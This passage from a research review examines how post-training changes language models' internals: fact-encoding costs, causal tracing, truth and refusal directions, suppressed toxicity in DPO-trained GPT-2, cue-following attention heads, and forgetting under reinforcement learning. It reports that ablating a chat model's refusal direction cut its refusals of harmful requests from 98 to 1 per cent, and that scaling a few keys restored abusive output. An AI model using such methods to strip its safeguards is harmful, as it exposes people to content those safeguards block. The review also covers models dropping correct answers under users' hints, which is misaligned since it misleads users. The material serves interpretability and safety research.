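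Changing only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods. This is a good reason not to define superficial changes as changes to the output layer alone.

Pretraining made good scores possible. On the mathematics problems, Olmo 3 7B reached at best 1.1 per cent when it started from random weights and 67.6 per cent when it started from the pretrained model. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement.

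Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. This interpretation calls for caution because the training data is shared and because post-training also raised the best score. On mathematics, SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. None of the programs they tried for the pretrained model reached 82.8 per cent, so these results do not show that it already had that ability.

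### The minimum cost of a new fact

Tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following mainly test skills. A short prompt can improve thousands of answers because they depend on the same skill. This doesn't work for arbitrary facts, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help a model give another's.

Suppose a developer wants to teach a finished model 10,000 new facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. Each fact takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so all of them together take

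10,000 × 10 = 100,000 bits

or 12.5 kilobytes. A better model doesn't reduce this figure. There are 2^100,000 possible sets of answers, and each set needs its own program. Fewer than 2^99,990 programs are more than ten bits shorter than 100,000 bits, so they can cover fewer than one in a thousand of the possible sets. The model cannot help because its weights were fixed before anyone chose the facts, and nothing in them favours the right answers. Accepting some errors saves only a little. At 90 per cent accuracy, the minimum is still about 85,000 bits.

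Fewer bits are enough if the model already gives the right answer some probability, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 4 takes only 2 bits to pick out. If the model has stored thousands of answers but needs the right prompt to produce them, one short prompt may bring out many at once. The length of the program could therefore level off for stored facts as the number of questions grows, but it must keep growing by about 10 bits for each new fact. Measuring that growth on facts would test the hypothesis's claim about knowledge more directly than tests on mathematics or translation can.

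The length of a single program cannot show whether an adaptation added knowledge, because an adaptation short enough to look superficial can still add a good deal. The 1.2 million bits that took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4 per cent in mathematics are tiny compared with its pretraining data, but they could specify 120,000 new facts of 10 bits each.

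## Comparing a model's internals before and after later training

A base model and the chatbot trained from it have the same number of layers, of the same sizes, so researchers can compare the two piece by piece and even move an internal state from one into the other. This can reveal changes that don't show up in test scores. Many of these comparisons concern a model's behaviour, such as refusing requests, and fewer concern the facts it has stored.

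### Causal tracing in three runs

Researchers call a token's list of numbers after a given layer a hidden state. Causal tracing looks for the hidden states that carry the information behind an answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt about the Space Needle:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all the hidden states.
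2. In the damaged run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the name. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved state back, at one token and one layer. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual.

The effect of the restored state is

tracing effect = P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the damaged run)

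Researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map where restoring a hidden state brings the answer back. They usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. The map describes hidden states, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, so it does not directly show which weights store the fact.

Du and colleagues used a false statement instead of noise. Their model had to label statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false. They saved its hidden states for the true statement, then ran it twice on "The city of Seattle is in France", first unchanged and then with one hidden state replaced by the one saved from the true statement. If the replacement moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", they counted that state's location as important. Their score was log[P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)], averaged over many pairs of statements.

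### Nearly the same map before and after

Du and colleagues made these maps for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with a version given only supervised fine-tuning and with the developer's finished chat model. Six sets of statements covered cities, comparisons of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, and a seventh came from the supervised training data. In 27 of the 28 comparisons, the maps from before and after the later training correlated at 0.967 or higher, and in 24 of them at more than 0.98.

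The exception was the supervised version of Mistral on negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation was −0.08. This model strongly favoured "TRUE" even for false statements, so restoring almost any state seemed to work. Tracing is informative only when a model can already distinguish the true statement from the false one.

The scoring method probably makes the maps look more alike. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of a map's range to zero. The remaining values were mostly at the city, the country and the last token. Two maps with zeros and a few peaks in the same places will correlate strongly even if the peaks differ in height, and individual values did differ by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Tracing an unrelated model on the same sentences would show how much of the correlation comes from the sentence pattern alone.

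Both statements end in "France" and differ only in the city, so the hidden state at "France" can matter only because attention has already brought in information about the city. The peak at "France" therefore shows where information travels, and the peak at the last token probably shows where the model prepares its answer. Neither peak has to be where the weights store anything about Paris.

### Same place, same contents?

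Post-training may have changed stored facts even if the maps from before and after it are similar. For example, a ROME edit makes a model look up "Paris" instead of "Seattle" at the end of "Space Needle", which changes the answer but could leave the map much the same.

The maps also don't show where a model stores facts that it first learns in post-training. The tested statements were simple and mostly well known. Even the set drawn from the supervised training data included "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", a fact that appears many times in any current base model's pretraining data. If the base model never learned a fact, there is no earlier map to compare. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers is more direct evidence on such facts, and it found that a small model stored them mainly in its feed-forward layers.

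Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing locates a fact well enough to guide an edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. If a large tracing effect marks the layer that stores the fact, edits should work best there.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

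ROME scored almost perfectly at every tested layer except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor of success for other editing methods, and for attempts to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Its best result came in a test that used the same noisy prompts as tracing, where the tracing effect explained about another 3 per cent of the variation in editing success.

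Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can outweigh what many other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same hidden state. Many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. On this view, tracing still shows where information about a fact appears as the model runs, but not where a developer has to edit the model to change it. The matching maps from Llama and Mistral are therefore stronger evidence of how these models process known facts than of which weights hold them.

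### Moving a state between models

Patching a saved state from one model into another tests contents more directly than comparing maps does. The procedure is otherwise the same as before. In forward patching, Du and colleagues took a state from the base model while it read a true statement and put it into the post-trained model while that model read the false one. In backward patching, they moved a state from the post-trained model into the base model.

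Forward patching almost always worked, while backward patching often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

The forward result is good evidence that post-training did not replace the way the model represents these facts, because the post-trained model's later layers could use a state produced by the base model. The backward failures are harder to interpret, but they could occur without the model having learned a new fact. The post-trained model may represent the same fact in a form that the base model's later layers cannot use, or it may have learned a new way to represent the decision to answer "TRUE".

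### A direction for truth and a direction for refusal

Du and colleagues also looked at how the models mark statements as true. They averaged a model's hidden states over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference:

truth direction = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

The further a new statement's hidden state lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to treat the statement as true. The researchers calculated the direction separately from the base model and from the finished Llama chat model, and the table shows how accurately each version classified statements in the chat model. They always tested each version on a kind of statement they had not used to find it.

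| Statements | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's truth direction worked about as well as the chat model's own. Adding it to the chat model's hidden states or subtracting it from them was also about as effective at changing the model's true-or-false answers. This is strong evidence that post-training kept the general marker of truth. It provides little evidence about particular facts, because the same marker can become attached to different statements. In Slocum and colleagues' probes of inserted facts, for example, many implanted falsehoods looked true.

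A refusal direction, calculated in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts, changed much more. The finished Llama chat model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. It refused only 1 per cent after Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction from its hidden states, but still refused 95 per cent when they removed the base model's direction instead. However, adding the base model's direction to a separate version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. Some of the base model's refusal mechanism can therefore survive, depending on the later training.

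Certain neurons in the last layer adjust how confident a model is without changing which answer ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the overconfidence found in post-trained models probably has another cause, which the comparison did not identify.

### A behaviour can disappear while its source remains

An older experiment shows how training can suppress something without removing it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce less abusive text. They began by finding the parts of the feed-forward layers that promote insults. The output of such a layer is a sum of vectors:

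output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the hidden state, each kᵢ is a key, each vᵢ is the vector paired with kᵢ, and σ is a fixed function. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's vector the layer adds. Some of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults.

Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model on pairs of polite and abusive continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse, but the vectors that promote insults hardly changed. Instead, small changes in many earlier vectors moved the hidden state away from the keys that activate these vectors, so the layers added less of them. When Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of these keys by ten, the score rose to 0.458.

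In every set of weights compared, the cosine similarity between the weights before and after DPO was above 0.99. This is weak evidence that little had changed, since these tiny differences were enough to halve the toxicity score. Multiplying the keys by ten restored the abuse, which is better evidence that its source was still there. But that is a drastic change, and it might make any model with these vectors more abusive.

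The experiment tested a model's tendency to use certain words, not its knowledge of facts. It shows that when a model stops producing an output, that is poor evidence that training erased what produced it. The same caution applies when a model stops giving a fact after post-training.

### Choosing between the prompt and memory

Two studies from 2026 tested more directly whether later training reuses existing parts of a model. One examined whether a model follows its prompt or what it learned earlier when the two conflict, for example when it learned that a company is based in Paris but the prompt says Rome. In this study, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters in nine ways and measured how often it followed the prompt.

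The researchers first asked the model questions without any supporting text and kept 1,089 facts that it knew. They then gave it a passage that contradicted each fact. Among answers that matched one source or the other, the starting model followed the passage in 55.8 per cent of cases. After five kinds of GRPO training, the figure was between 56.3 and 59.5 per cent. Supervised training on conflicting passages raised it to 62.0 per cent, and DPO raised it to 64.6 per cent. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the figure from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent.

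Most of the GRPO variants did not reward following the passage, and the training recipes also differed in data and length, so the results can't be used to rank the methods in general. The models were trained so that several could be compared with the same starting point.

Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most for following the passage. An attention head is a unit within an attention layer, with its own pattern of attention. In the trained models they examined, seven or eight of the top eight heads were the same as in the starting model. None of these eight heads ranked in the top eight on a matching test of recall from memory, so they were not simply the heads that matter for every task.

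They also calculated a direction from the starting model, before any of the training, as the difference between its average hidden states when it followed the passage and when it followed its memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO-trained model cut the share of known facts on which it followed the passage to 42.5 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent after subtracting a random direction of the same size. Some of this drop came from an increase in answers that matched neither source.

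Adding the direction to the starting model made it behave more like the trained one. On 137 known facts, the starting model followed the passage in 46.7 per cent of cases and the DPO-trained model in 75.9 per cent. With the direction added, the starting model reached 56.9 per cent, so the share of the gain recovered was

(56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) = 35 per cent

A stronger push recovered 40 per cent of the gain but changed the model's other predictions by more than the researchers allowed. The rest of the gain may have come from DPO using the same direction more selectively, or from something DPO added that these tests did not measure.

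The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the "pre-existing" machinery could come from either pretraining or that tuning. At the strengths used, adding the direction barely changed the model's answers to questions without a passage. A model that repeats a false passage can therefore still have the correct fact stored, so a test for factual forgetting needs questions without such passages.

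### One set of heads behind several biases

Something similar happens when a user hints at a wrong answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". They looked at questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but incorrectly with it.

They then replaced the output of selected attention heads with the output those heads gave without the cue. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the output of eight selected heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switched answers, across four types of cue. Doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The correct answer was still available in these cases, but the cue had overridden it.

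Gupta and colleagues found that the chat format accounted for much of the difference in how often base and chat models followed users' cues. Most of the base models could hardly answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. This can make base models look less prone to cue-following and suggest that alignment teaches models to agree with users. In plain text, however, the base models often followed cues, and post-trained models tested the same way did so significantly less in four of six cases.

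Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing cues, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Without any fine-tuning, putting eight ordinary exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate of following cues from 22 to 69 per cent on a set of questions where a chat model had followed them. The base model must therefore already have had much of what it needed to follow cues.

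Cues had a larger effect after the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons between a DPO model and the model trained from it. To find out why, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two models in six middle layers, while each model kept its own weights. In both model families tested, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, giving either model the other's patterns moved its response to suggested answers 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level.

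In the control tests on Tulu, some random sets of layers did equally well because they happened to include another layer of the mechanism. When the researchers excluded that layer, no random set moved the response by as much as 30 per cent. The findings also apply more to multiple-choice questions than to ordinary conversation, since the same heads played only a modest part in free-form answers.

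Other research suggests that some kinds of training bring new parts into use. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which supervised training for reasoning added a group of new attention heads, while GRPO activated far fewer. It also reviews evidence that base models already have a direction for backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another). Reasoning models seem to learn when to use that direction.

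Changes from reinforcement learning can be quite local. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) took many concepts and tracked the region of hidden states each one occupied as a model was trained on mathematics. A few regions became more concentrated at particular layers, but most barely changed. A stable region for a concept, such as a unit of measurement, does not show that every fact involving that concept is intact.

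### How many weights change, and where

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also differ in how many of a model's weights they change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference methods, including DPO, left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged.

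Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and together these changes could alter almost every direction in which a matrix acts. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

They suggest that the main cause is training on text the model was already likely to write, which requires only small adjustments. In support of this, supervised training on selected answers from the model itself also changed relatively few weights. However, the published models differed in their training settings. The 16-bit number format can also round very small changes away, so "unchanged" means only that no change above the threshold remained after rounding.

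A sparse update could still add or damage facts. DPO changed 18.6 per cent of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, which is about 1.5 billion weights, and ROME can replace a fact by changing just one matrix. A dense update does not necessarily add or damage facts, since Ye and colleagues could undo most of the updates from fine-tuning without harming factual answers.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the size of the changes from supervised training instead of counting them. In OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and in Mistral 7B, the largest changes were in the final layers. The hidden states also changed most there. In the largest OLMo model, a measure of similarity between the base and tuned models' hidden states stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end.

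Zhao and colleagues measured weight changes only in the attention layers, and conclude that forgetting happens mainly in the final layers, where new information overwrites old. Their evidence does not establish this for facts, because their measurements would miss any facts overwritten in the feed-forward layers. Large changes near the output could also reflect a new style of answering, since those layers most directly affect the choice of words.

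### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested several explanations for why reinforcement learning tends to preserve what a model could already do. They found that neither the size nor the sparsity of weight changes consistently predicted forgetting, although Mukherjee and colleagues suggest sparse updates as an explanation.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either supervised training or GRPO. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared those that did equally well on the new task. GRPO left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them. The benchmarks ranged from general knowledge to programming, so a lower score could reflect a lost fact, a lost skill or a changed style.

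The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model:

shift = average over new-task prompts of KL(original model ‖ trained model)

A curve based on this number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96 per cent in a much smaller network that classified images.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test what reduces forgetting. The network had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many different sets of labels were equally correct. They calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already predicted and used those for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers protected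 the old abilities, and reinforcement learning tends to provide suitable answers because the model writes them itself.

New facts don't offer the same freedom, because there is usually only one right answer. Suppose training has to raise the probability of that answer to 0.9, while the other answers keep their relative proportions. If the original model already gave it a probability of 0.5, the shift is

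0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.5

If the model is guessing among 500 employers, the same calculation gives about 2.3. Any training method will cause most of that shift, because it follows from learning the fact. Strengthening a partly learned answer should therefore cause less forgetting than storing a new one, which fits the results from instruction tuning.

The shift on the new task cannot fully explain the damage to old facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, realistic names damaged old facts far more than random identifiers did, although the possible answers were the same and the shift should have been similar. The damage also depends on which existing associations the new ones resemble.
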